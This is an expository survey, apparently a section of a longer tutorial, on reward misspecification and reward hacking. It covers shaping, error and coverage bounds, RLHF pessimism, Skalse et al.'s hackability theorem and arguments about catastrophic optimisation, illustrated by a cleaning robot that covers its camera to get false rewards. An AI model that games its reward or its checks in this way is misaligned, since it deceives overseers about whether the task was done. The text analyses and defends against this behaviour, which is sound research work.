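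Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020) use this fact in *Policy Learning Using Weak Supervision* to train without knowing the error rates. They subtract from each noisy reward a second one, drawn at random from all states and actions. On average, the difference is J·r* plus a constant, and they prove that Q-learning with it converges to the optimal policy when J is positive. The number of samples needed grows by a factor of at most order 1/J². The constant can still do harm if the policy affects when an episode ends, as it did for the robot that gained by leaving the room dirty.

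Designers also add bonuses to guide a learner towards a sparse reward, which is called shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that is always safe. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over the first T steps of any path, the discounted bonuses add up to

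[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs and cancels. If the potentials are bounded, γᵀΦ(s_T) goes to zero as T grows, so the bonuses total −Φ(s₀) on every path. This changes every policy's return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best, and a policy within ε of it stays within ε.

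Potential-based shaping can only change how fast the learner reaches an optimal policy. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learner that receives the bonuses makes equivalent updates to one that doesn't but starts with Φ(s) added to its Q-values. The two behave identically if they choose actions only by the differences between Q-values. The ideal potential is the optimal value of each state. An action's average shaped reward is then zero if the action is optimal and negative otherwise, so the learner can compare actions by their immediate rewards. A badly chosen potential has the same effect as poor initial Q-values and can slow learning.

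### Why other bonuses can fail

Klassen's lecture on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), gives the example of a bicycle that has to cross a row of states to reach a goal worth 100. Each step costs 1, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for every step towards the goal. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back still costs 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1, and the best policy is to repeat this forever.

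Randløv and Alstrøm reported the same failure in 1998. They rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards its goal without punishing it for driving away, and it learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. A potential that rises by 3 with each state would have prevented the failure in Klassen's example. It adds 3 for a step forward and subtracts 3 for a step back, so the round trip gives a total reward of −2, as it did before shaping.

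Ng and colleagues also proved that potential-based bonuses are the only ones a designer can safely add without knowing more about the task. Bahrpeyma (2026) points out in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that this means no other form is safe for all transition probabilities, though a particular bonus may still be harmless in a particular task. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) strengthens the result by showing that potential-based bonuses remain the only safe choice even if the guarantee has to hold for only a much smaller set of transition probabilities.

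In a single known task, many more changes are harmless. Lowering the cleaning robot's reward for a full clean from 0.8 to 0.7 does not correspond to any potential, but a full clean still gets the highest reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies. In essence, the actions with the highest Q-value in each state must stay the same.

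The potential may also change during training, for example when the designer bases it on the learner's improving value estimates. The sum still cancels if each state has the same potential when the learner leaves it as when the learner arrived. Bahrpeyma warns that learners that store and reuse experience can break this condition. If the program recomputes the potential of the state the learner reached but keeps the old potential of the state the learner left, the terms no longer cancel. Recomputing both restores the safe form, but the reward then changes slightly each time the potential is revised.

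### What happens at the end of an episode

If an episode stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not shrink to zero, and it depends on the final state. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. If we leave out the potential of the previous state, which is the same for both, the learner receives 1000γ for entering the first and 100 + 10γ for entering the second. With γ = 0.9 these are 900 and 109, so the learner prefers the state with no reward. The same happens for any γ above 10/99.

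The remedy is to set the potential to zero in whatever state the episode ends in, including when it ends because time ran out. Setting the last bonus to zero instead, as Grześ proposed earlier, only moves the problem one step back, because the states before the final ones can have the same misleading potentials.

A related method makes other bonuses safe, such as curiosity rewards for reaching unfamiliar states. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes this method, which at the last step subtracts all the bonuses the learner has collected. This leaves the optimal policy unchanged if no bonus depends on later actions. But the learner then has to connect one large deduction at the end with everything that led to it, which is the credit assignment problem again.

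### Errors of limited size everywhere

Now suppose the observed reward is really wrong, but by at most ε for every state and action. The designer's loss is the sum of the reward error on the best policy, the optimisation error and the reward error on the learned policy. Each reward error is an average of the individual errors, weighted by the policy's visits and divided by 1−γ, so neither can exceed ε/(1−γ). If training finds the policy with the highest observed return, the optimisation error is at most zero. Therefore

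intended return lost ≤ 2ε/(1−γ)

With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 1.0 out of a largest possible return of 10. If training does not reach the highest observed return, the shortfall adds to the bound.

No better bound holds for all tasks. Suppose two actions earn 0.55 and 0.45 at every step, and the errors make both look like 0.50. An optimiser may then choose the worse action every time and lose 0.1 per step, or exactly 1.0 in total.

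In many tasks, the loss is smaller than the bound allows. In the robot's single decision, a full clean earns 0.3 more than the next best action, so errors below 0.15 can't change the choice and cause no loss. The bound also counts harmless changes to the reward as errors. The random camera errors described earlier shift the robot's average rewards by up to 0.2 but keep their order, so the bound allows a loss of 0.4 on one decision while the real loss is zero. A designer can therefore rescale and shape the observed reward before measuring ε, and use whichever version comes closest to the intended reward.

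### Why a small average error promises much less

Developers cannot check a learned reward on every state and action, so they test it on a sample to estimate its average error over the data. Suppose the robot covers its camera in 0.1% of the data, and the observed reward for that action is wrongly 1 but is correct for the other two actions. The average error is 0.001, but the optimised policy always covers the camera and loses 0.8, the most that any policy can lose here. A test on 1,000 samples would have a 37% chance of containing no example of the robot covering its camera.

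The coverage factor C(π), the largest ratio between how often a policy and the data visit a state and action, connects the two numbers. No error can weigh more than C(π) times as much under the policy as it does in the data. If ε̄ is the average size of the error in the data, the reward error on π is at most C(π)·ε̄/(1−γ), and

intended return lost ≤ (C(π*) + C(π̂)) · ε̄/(1−γ)

If the rest of the data is split evenly between the robot's two useful actions, C is about 2 for always cleaning the room and 1,000 for always covering the camera. The factor 1/(1−γ) drops out for this single decision, so the bound is 1.002, which guarantees nothing. If the optimiser had chosen to clean half the room, the bound would have been 0.004, which is less than the actual loss of 0.3. An optimiser of this observed reward would never choose that action, so this does not contradict the bound.

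Training usually minimises a squared error, which puts the factor C(π) under a square root. The reward error on π is then at most √(C(π) · mean squared error)/(1−γ). For the camera, the mean squared error is also 0.001, so the bound on the learned policy's error is √(1000 · 0.001) = 1, which equals the actual error.

C(π̂) depends on which policy training chooses, so a guarantee made in advance has to use the worst coverage of any policy the optimiser might pick. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) limits this requirement to actions that the candidate reward functions could lead the optimiser to select. If every candidate gives a low reward for covering the camera, the data need not include that action. The guarantee then depends less on the data and more on the designer's choice of candidates.

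### Which data make a low error safe

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study the gap between average error and regret. They call a data distribution safe if every observed reward with average error below a given threshold leads to acceptably low regret when optimised.

They prove that data which include every state and action are safe if the threshold is low enough. This holds because the error on the rarest state-action pair, which makes up a share μ_min of the data, is at most ε̄/μ_min, so the bound for errors of limited size gives a loss of at most 2ε̄/(μ_min(1−γ)). The threshold may need to be very low. To guarantee that the robot loses at most 0.1 when only 0.1% of the data cover the camera, this argument requires an average error of at most 0.00005.

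For a fixed error threshold, however, some tasks have no safe data. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and a task has more than 1,000 worthless actions. In any dataset, at least one of these actions makes up less than 0.001 of the data. If the observed reward wrongly gives that action a 1 and is correct everywhere else, its average error is below 0.001, yet optimising it can produce a worthless policy. A language model can give far more than 1,000 worthless responses to a prompt.

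For a given task, Fluri and colleagues reduce safety to a list of linear inequalities. The robot's task shows where the inequalities come from. Suppose the designer accepts a loss of up to 0.3, so the only unacceptable outcome is a policy that sometimes covers the camera. To produce that policy, the error in the reward has to make covering the camera look at least as good as the other actions. The table lists the smallest errors that do this, and every other such error is at least as large as one of them.

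| Change to the reward | Average error | Camera covered in 0.1% of the data | Camera covered in half of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise covering to 0.8 | 0.8 × share of covering | 0.0008 | 0.4 |
| Raise covering to 0.5, lower the full clean to 0.5 | 0.5 × share of covering + 0.3 × share of full cleans | 0.15 | 0.4 |
| Lower the full clean and the half clean to 0 | 0.8 × share of full cleans + 0.5 × share of half cleans | 0.65 | 0.4 |

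The last column assumes that the other half of the data is full cleans. Data are safe only if the average error stays below the smallest number in the column. Splitting the data evenly between the best and worst actions raises this limit from 0.0008 to 0.4, the highest any split can reach. Labels on unwanted behaviour are therefore useful, because they prevent the reward from overrating it.

Fluri and colleagues also show that penalising departures from the reference policy does not remove the problem. Suppose the reference policy covers the camera in 0.1% of episodes and otherwise cleans the room, the data come from that policy, and the KL penalty has weight β = 0.1. If the observed reward for covering the camera is 1, the best penalised policy covers it in only 0.7% of episodes. If a learned reward model assigns 1.95 instead, that figure rises to 99%, yet the model's average error is still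 only 0.002. As an action becomes rarer, the reward needed to overcome the penalty grows only logarithmically, while the action's weight in the average error shrinks proportionally. A low average error therefore does not guarantee the intended behaviour, even with a penalty of fixed strength. In this example, clipping the learned rewards to the known range from 0 to 1 would help a great deal.

The penalty does give a guarantee when the reward error is bounded everywhere. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) bounds the coverage coefficient, which measures how poorly a penalised policy trained on the wrong reward covers the policy that the right reward would have produced. If no error exceeds ε, the coefficient is at most exp(2ε/β). For ε = 0.05, this bound is 2.7 at β = 0.1 but about 22,000 at β = 0.01.

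### Pessimism where data are thin

Optimism about rarely tried actions works only if the learner can try them and correct its mistakes, which a learner with a fixed dataset cannot do. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism then leads to policies that confidently choose actions the data barely cover. Pessimism instead subtracts from each estimate a penalty that grows with the estimate's uncertainty.

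Suppose the true reward of each action a lies within Γ(a) of its estimate. A pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest lower limit, which is the estimate minus Γ(a). The true reward of its choice is at least that limit, and so at least the lower limit of the best action, a*. That lower limit is at most 2Γ(a*) below the true reward of a*, so the learner loses at most 2Γ(a*), however uncertain the other estimates are. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) contrasts this with choosing the highest estimate, whose guarantee depends on the worst error over all actions. In the coverage bound, pessimism removes the need to cover the learned policy, so the only coverage term left is C(π*).

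Suppose the robot's data contain about 500 full cleans, 500 half cleans and one attempt in which it covered the camera and got a false reading of 1. With Γ = 1/√n for an action tried n times, the lower limits are about 0.76 for the full clean, 0.46 for the half clean and 0 for covering the camera, so the robot cleans the whole room.

### Learning a reward from comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns from their choices, and a policy trains on the reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse this process under the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that a rater prefers response A to response B with probability

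1 / (1 + exp(r*(B) − r*(A)))

They also assume that r* is linear in d known features. The reward model is usually the maximum likelihood estimate, which makes the observed choices most probable. Zhu and colleagues construct a task with four actions in which the policy that maximises this estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. In the same task, a pessimistic policy's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

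A single comparison can cause such a failure. Suppose raters compare full cleans with half cleans many thousands of times, but compare covering the camera with a half clean only once. If the intended reward is 0 for covering the camera and 0.5 for a half clean, the rater prefers the covered camera 38% of the time. When that happens, the maximum likelihood estimate gives covering the camera the highest reward the model allows, because the only comparison that includes it favours it. The robot then covers the camera and loses 0.8, so the expected loss is about 0.3. More comparisons between full and half cleans don't reduce this loss.

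The pessimistic version considers every reward function that fits the comparisons reasonably well, and scores each policy by the least favourable of them. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is at most of order

Λ · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

where Λ measures how poorly the comparisons cover the features of the best policy. Zhu and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the order Λ√(d/n) in the worst case. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many comparisons, and so does making up for a Λ twice as large.

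Comparisons show only differences between rewards, so the method measures each policy's features relative to a reference point, for which Zhu and colleagues recommend the most common features in the data. Without a reference point, the uncertainty can look unlimited even when the comparisons are enough to choose a policy.

The constant in the bound grows exponentially with the range of possible rewards. A rater picks the better response 99.3% of the time when its reward is higher by 5, and 99.995% of the time when it is higher by 10. It is hard to tell these rates apart with only a few hundred choices.

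Later work extends the guarantee to longer tasks and to limited labelling budgets. Earlier analyses of comparisons between whole episodes often required data that cover whole episodes, but *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) needs only data that cover the best policy's individual states and actions. As with outcome feedback, this can avoid a coverage factor that grows exponentially with episode length. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) studies which parts of an existing dataset to label when labels are scarce. It also proves that if the best policy relies on a feature direction that appears nowhere in the dataset, no choice of labels can recover it.

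Setting the penalty is harder in practice. The pessimistic method in *Pointwise or Pairwise* needs an upper limit, known in advance, on how far the best candidate reward function is from the truth. A worst-case limit is always available but may be so large that the penalty outweighs the estimates. Zhu and colleagues say their algorithm may not be directly usable for neural networks, and they regard the common penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough substitute.

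Another substitute is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes replacing the single score with a probability distribution over rewards and deriving one effective reward from it for training. One option is to use the minimum, over all alternative distributions, of the average reward plus τ times the KL divergence from the original distribution. For a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s, this equals m − s²/(2τ). With τ = 1, a response rated 0.9 ± 0.5 scores 0.775, while one rated 0.8 ± 0.1 scores higher, at 0.795.

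All these methods treat uncertainty as a shortage of data, so they don't protect against a reward that is consistently wrong. If the robot's dataset grows in the same proportions and covering the camera still always gives a reading of 1, Γ for that action keeps shrinking. After about 23 false readings, from some 23,000 attempts, the action's lower limit passes that of the full clean, and the pessimistic robot covers its camera. The same happens with comparisons if raters consistently prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. More data then reduce the uncertainty in the reward model's estimate of the raters' preference, and the guarantee holds for that preference instead of for r*.

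## When an observed reward can be hacked

The bounds on reward errors compare the learned policy with the best one. But training often stops before it reaches an optimum, and a designer may also want to know whether the policy is actually improving during training. This calls for a stronger property, that no change of policy raises the observed return while lowering the intended return.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this idea into a definition. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

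V(π′; r̃) > V(π; r̃) and V(π′; r*) < V(π; r*)

An observed reward and the intended reward r* are unhackable if they never rank two policies in opposite orders. A tie under either reward does not count as a reversal, so two kinds of observed reward are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, and an equivalent one ranks all policies exactly as r* does. The open question was whether a useful reward could be unhackable without being trivial or equivalent.

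### A correct ranking of actions is not enough

Let the cleaning robot's camera give a false reading of 1 in 10% of the episodes in which the robot covers it, and read correctly otherwise. The average observed rewards are then 0.8 for a full clean, 0.5 for a half clean and 0.1 for covering the camera, against intended rewards of 0.8, 0.5 and 0. The order of the actions is right, and always doing a full clean is the best policy under both rewards. Now compare two policies that mix the actions:

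| Policy | Full clean | Half clean | Cover camera | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| After | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.49 | 0.45 |

For every five fewer half cleans, the robot does three more full cleans and covers the camera two more times. This exchange lowers the intended reward by 0.1 (2.4 gained, 2.5 lost). But covering the camera twice more adds 0.2 to the observed reward, so the observed reward rises by 0.1.

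This reward is hackable even though its optimum is exactly what the designer wants. A reward can also be unhackable but have a bad optimum. A broken camera that always reads 0 gives a trivial reward, which is unhackable, but every policy is optimal under it, including always covering the camera. Hackability depends on comparisons between pairs of policies, whereas a bad optimum depends only on which policy a perfect optimiser ends up with. The camera that always reads 1 when covered gives a reward that is hackable and has a bad optimum.

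### Why almost every imperfect reward is hackable

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem covers any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, if neither the observed reward nor the intended reward r* is trivial, the observed reward is unhackable only if it is equivalent to r*.

The proof rests on the linearity of expected return in the visit distribution d. A compact version has three steps.

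The first step is to find which changes in d are possible. Visit distributions satisfy linear constraints, such as summing to 1, so they all lie in an affine space. If a policy takes every action with positive probability, its visit distribution can change slightly in any direction within that space, because each nearby point in the space is the visit distribution of exactly one policy, π(a|s) = d(s,a) / Σ d(s,a′), where the sum is over all actions a′.

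Next, a small step v changes the return by v·r/(1−γ), so only the part of the reward that lies within the flat space has any effect. Let g̃ and g* be these parts of r̃ and r*, each rescaled to length 1. Neither part is zero, because neither reward is trivial. Now take a small step in the direction g̃ − g*. Up to positive factors, the returns change by

observed: g̃·(g̃ − g*) = 1 − g̃·g*
intended: g*·(g̃ − g*) = g̃·g* − 1

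The dot product of two vectors of length 1 is less than 1 unless the vectors are identical. If they differ, the step therefore raises the observed return and lowers the intended one, so the observed reward is hackable.

The only remaining case is g̃ = g*. The observed return of every policy is then a positive multiple of its intended return plus a constant, so both rewards rank all policies the same way.

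The argument also shows that the only useful rewards that are unhackable are rescaled copies of r*, possibly with a constant or a potential-based bonus added. Any other addition has a part inside the flat space. Rescaling and these two additions are the same changes that the previous section found to be safe.

In the robot's single decision, subtracting a reward's average over the three actions leaves its flat-space part, which is (0.37, 0.07, −0.43) for the intended reward and (0.33, 0.03, −0.37) for the observed one. The two directions are only about 3.5 degrees apart, but the theorem requires an exact match. The direction g̃ − g* corresponds almost exactly to replacing five half cleans with three full cleans and two covered cameras.

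Skalse and colleagues show that the theorem still applies when policies are restricted to those within ε of the best observed return, for any ε above 0, or to those that are nearly deterministic, because both sets contain open sets. For example, suppose a robot does a full clean 95% of the time and a half clean 5% of the time. If it switches to doing a full clean 98% of the time and covering the camera 2% of the time, the observed return rises from 0.785 to 0.786 and the intended return falls from 0.785 to 0.784.

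The theorem also applies to narrow tasks. A reward for cleaning leaves out most of what the owner cares about, so it is hackable relative to a reward that includes all of it. Skalse and colleagues also expect nearly every learned reward to be hackable. They recommend using such rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment, but they caution against drawing strong conclusions from such a strict definition.

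### Finite sets of policies

The proof relies on being able to change a policy slightly in any direction, which is not possible within a finite set of policies. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. If the rooms are equally valuable and the observed reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, switching from one choice of rooms to another cannot raise the observed reward while lowering the intended one. If the observed reward counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone earns more observed reward than cleaning both other rooms but is worth less. When the rooms differ in value, whether the observed reward can safely ignore the differences depends on their size. Counting each room as 1 is unhackable when the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, but hackable when they are 1, 1.5 and 3, because the third room is then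 worth more than the other two together.

Their second theorem stated that for any finite set containing two policies with different visit distributions, some observed reward is unhackable without being trivial or equivalent to the intended one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that this holds only if the visit distributions do not all lie on one line. With just two policies, any non-trivial reward either ranks them as r* does, which makes it equivalent, or reverses the ranking, which makes it hackable. Adding a policy that chooses between the two by coin toss does not change this, because its return is always halfway between theirs.

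The original proof works with the extra condition. It changes r* gradually into its opposite, −r*, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. Returns change continuously along the path, so a strict preference must become a tie before it reverses. Where this first happens, the reward reverses no preference, but it is no longer equivalent to r*.

Lowering the robot's observed reward for a full clean from 0.8 to 0.5 produces such a tie with a half clean. The resulting rewards (0.5, 0.5, 0) are unhackable if the robot must always repeat one action, although an optimiser may still choose half cleans and lose 0.3 in intended return. They are hackable if the robot can mix actions, because switching from 90% full cleans and 10% covered cameras to only half cleans raises the observed return from 0.45 to 0.5 but lowers the intended return from 0.72 to 0.5.

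The existence result therefore matters most to a developer who uses the reward to choose among a few finished policies. Even then, it guarantees only that some suitable reward exists, not that the developer's reward is suitable.

### The same problem in learned world models

Some learners plan with a world model, a learned approximation of the transition probabilities. This model can be wrong even when the reward is exactly right. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a model exploitable if some policy performs better than another under the model but worse in the real environment.

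The linear proof does not apply here because expected return is not linear in the transition probabilities. The paper instead uses the fact that, for fixed transitions, return is a ratio of two polynomials in the policy's action probabilities. At any policy, either the gradients of return under the model and the environment point the same way, or some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other. If the gradients point the same way throughout an open set, the two rankings must agree everywhere, because the behaviour of such functions on an open set determines their behaviour everywhere. So on any policy set that contains an open set, a model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or one of the two returns is constant. Skalse and colleagues' theorem follows as a special case.

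The paper shows that no matching existence result holds for finite sets under the same conditions. Its counterexample consists of three policies that every possible transition model ranks in the same order, so no unexploitable model can rank them differently. This is less worrying than it sounds, because even a wrong model ranks these policies correctly.

The paper also offers a guarantee that tolerates small disagreements. Let δ be the most by which the model can misstate the probability of any set of next states. With rewards between 0 and 1, the model and the environment never disagree about a pair of policies by more than ε each, provided that the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

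H = [ 1 + ε + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ) ] / 2

With ε = 1 and δ = 1%, H is 11, so γ can be at most about 0.91. Planning at γ = 0.99 with the same tolerance requires δ to be about 0.01%. The bound is tight, so in the worst case a horizon ten times as long requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

### How much a hackable reward can cost

The definition counts every reversal, however small or unlikely, which is the obvious objection to it. The robot's observed reward differs from the intended one only in that it adds 0.1 for covering the camera. The worst possible change is from only half cleans to 57% full cleans and 43% covered cameras. It lowers the intended return by 0.043 and leaves the observed return the same, so no change that raises the observed return can lower the intended return by more than 0.043.

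Training may also never make a harmful exchange. If the robot has a separate score for each action and follows exact gradients of observed return, the intended return changes at the rate

Σ π(a)² · A(a) · A*(a)

where A and A* are the advantages under the observed and intended rewards. For the rewards in the table, this sum is positive at every policy that mixes the three actions. The intended return therefore rises throughout training, even though the reward is hackable. A network in which full cleaning and covering the camera share features could behave differently.

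Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict", mainly because it is symmetric. A policy with a low observed return and a high intended return makes a reward hackable, as does one with the opposite combination, but training is unlikely to find the first kind. Their example is that an agent that learns to wash dishes will not happen to solve climate change. They suggest ignoring reversals below some size ε, or weighting each reversal by the probability that training encounters it. Later work defines hacking by comparison with a reference policy instead.

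The strict version is still defensible because nobody can reliably predict which policies a deep reinforcement learning run will pass through. Observed and intended return sometimes rise together before the intended return suddenly collapses. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and saw hacking in five. An unhackable reward would rule out such failures, whose probability and size are otherwise unknown.

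### Measuring catastrophe

Hackability also does not distinguish a disappointing policy from a disastrous one. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that regret has the same limitation, because a policy can fall far short of the best one and still do some good. They compare performance with two other values:

- The baseline value is the expected intended return if nobody deploys the agent. Anything lower means that the agent did harm.
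- The orthogonal value is the expected intended return when the world follows a course unrelated to the designer's preferences. Formally, the sequence of states is independent of r* and comes from the distribution with the shortest computer program.

Performance is η-catastrophic, for η between 0 and 1, if it is at most

η · (orthogonal value) + (1−η) · (baseline value)

All these values are averages over the designer's uncertainty about the environment and about how to write down their preferences. In one example, a state moves around a 48-by-48 grid, with a good region and a bad region in unknown places. Past human activity has brought the state close to the good region, and continued activity brings it closer. The baseline value is about 7.8 and the orthogonal value is 0, so a performance of 3.9 or less is 0.5-catastrophic.

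Marklund and colleagues use the game Minecraft to argue that the scale matches ordinary judgement. In their example, a player has spent a long time building a city. The program for choosing every block at random is only 12 symbols long, and the result contains no city. A program that short can't describe a good city or the city the player would hate most. The orthogonal value therefore represents losing what people have built, which is far worse than making no progress but far better than deliberate malice.

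By this measure, a robot that covers its camera may do no harm. It scores 0.8 below the best policy, but if the house ends up as it would have been without a robot, its performance equals the baseline. If the intended reward includes the state of the house, a robot that wrecks the house to get a reading of 1 would score well below the baseline.

The definition has weak points, some of which Marklund and colleagues acknowledge. It makes sense only if the baseline value is above the orthogonal value. The simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and one could construct a language in which the best city has the shortest program. The claim that every very short program gives a catastrophic result rests on an informal argument rather than a proof. Estimating either value requires a probability distribution over the designer's own preferences, which is hard to write down.

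### Arguments from omitted features

The theorem on hackability shows that harmful exchanges exist. Three other arguments are meant to show that optimisation will make these exchanges, because an observed reward always leaves something out.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) studies an observed reward that depends on only some of the features that matter to the designer. According to Skalse and colleagues, optimising such a reward can drive the intended reward arbitrarily low if each feature has decreasing marginal value and increasing opportunity cost.

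A simpler example shows the harm of omitting part of the intended reward from the observed one. A robot divides its time between two rooms in shares a and b. The intended reward is log a + log b, but the observed reward is only log a. An equal split gives an intended reward of −1.4. Spending more time in the first room always raises the observed reward, but the intended reward falls to −4.6 when a is 99% and to −9.2 when a is 99.99%. If the intended reward were √a + √b instead, neglecting the second room completely would lower it only from 1.41 to 1.

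The result in this example therefore assumes that the omitted feature competes with the rewarded one for a scarce resource and that the loss from neglecting it is unbounded. The argument weakens if the two features improve together or if the loss is bounded. In the three-room example, the robot can clean every room, so leaving one room out of the reward creates no pressure to neglect it.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt a model from economics in which workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. They start from four premises that they consider undeniable:

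1. The quality of an output has N dimensions, with N at least 2.
2. The evaluation covers only K of them, with K less than N.
3. The agent responds to the evaluation.
4. The agent has limited effort to divide among the dimensions.

They also assume that effort on each dimension has diminishing returns, and that the agent behaves as if dimension i had weight λrᵢ + (1−λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it and (1−λ)wᵢ if not. Here wᵢ is the dimension's true importance, rᵢ is its weight in the evaluation, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the evaluation's share of influence on the agent. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never puts more effort into an omitted dimension than the ideal allocation would, and that total quality falls short of the ideal.

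Suppose two dimensions are equally important but only one is measured, with λ = 0.5, rᵢ = wᵢ = 1 and quality equal to the square root of effort. The agent then spends 80% of its effort on the measured dimension and 20% on the other. Total quality is 1.34, which is 5% below the 1.41 from an equal split, and the agent is still far more useful than one that does nothing. The theorem shows only that performance is below the best possible, which is a weak sense of "reward hacking".

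The conclusion also does not follow from K being less than N. Wang and Huang define intended quality as a single weighted sum of all N dimensions. An evaluator that reports this sum has K = 1, yet an agent that maximises it produces the ideal allocation. They reject single overall scores because the agent can then optimise in only one direction, but their intended objective is also a single direction. Their result depends on the assumption that the evaluation gives omitted dimensions no weight. That is plausible for a test suite that never checks readability, but less so for a human rater who forms an overall impression. Wang and Huang also concede that effort on one dimension may improve another, which reduces the distortion.

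If an agent has T tools and a fixed fraction α of all pairs of tools can interact, the tools create at least T + αT(T−1)/2 dimensions of quality. When α is 0.1 and developers can evaluate five dimensions per tool, they can cover at most 84% of the dimensions for 100 tools, and about 10% for 1,000. Wang and Huang infer that hacking becomes more severe without limit as tools are added. But these percentages only count dimensions, and most of the uncovered ones might matter very little. Their first theorem compares the agent with the ideal and does not show that the loss grows as the covered fraction falls.

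Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, aim for a much stronger conclusion. They argue that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe under virtually any fixed objective that scores outcomes, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information. Their model has these main premises:

1. The observed reward depends only on the outcome, not on the actions that led to it.
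2. The observed reward contains limited information about the intended one. If the designer sends a message of k bits, it contains at most k bits.
3. Once the designer's preferences are fixed, the observed reward does not depend on the environment.
4. The agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest observed reward.
5. The vast majority of outcomes are worth far less to the designer than the present state of affairs.

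A counting argument shows why a perfect optimiser is likely to fail when information is limited and good outcomes are rare. In a given environment, a 100-bit message can lead the optimiser to at most 2¹⁰⁰ different outcomes. Suppose there are many equally likely sets of preferences, and any one outcome is acceptable under only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. The chance that the agent reaches an acceptable outcome is then at most one in 2⁹⁰⁰. An agent that acts at random is safe because it lacks the competence to move the world far from its present state. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and also produces valuable outcomes.

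The premise that acceptable outcomes are rare is the hardest to check. Marklund and colleagues support it by imagining a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to maximise the output of a randomly initialised network. Their early definition of catastrophe relied on the same idea, because it used the value achieved by optimising an unrelated reward. In their later paper on catastrophic performance, they call that kind of definition problematic because it depends on what such an optimiser would do in a given environment.

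The designer may also need to supply less information than it seems, because the present state of the world already reflects human preferences, as the later paper emphasises. An objective that rewards keeping most things as they are takes few bits to state, since the rest of the information is already in the world. However, a capable agent might only appear to satisfy it.

The assumption that the reward is independent of the environment fits a designer who writes an objective once and never revises it. The assumption fails when developers see an agent exploit the reward and then correct the reward, because the correction uses information about the environment. Developers can only correct for exploits that someone has seen, so corrections help most when an agent's capability grows gradually and its early exploits do little damage.

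## Limiting how hard the reward is optimised

A hackable reward can still be useful if optimisation stops soon enough. Suppose the cleaning robot starts from a reference policy that cleans the whole room in 49.5% of episodes, cleans half the room in 49.5% and covers the camera in 1%. The camera always reads 1 when covered and is otherwise correct. The table gives the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β. A smaller β means harder optimisation.

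| β | Full clean | Half clean | Camera covered | Observed return | Intended return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (reference policy) | 49.5% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 56.6% | 42.0% | 1.4% | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 0.2 | 78.2% | 17.5% | 4.3% | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 83.4% | 4.2% | 12.4% | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| 0.05 | 47.5% | 0.1% | 52.4% | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| 0.02 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 1.00 | 0.00 |

At first, most of the gain comes from replacing half cleans with full ones, which raises both returns. Once few half cleans are left, the robot can raise the observed return only by covering the camera more often.

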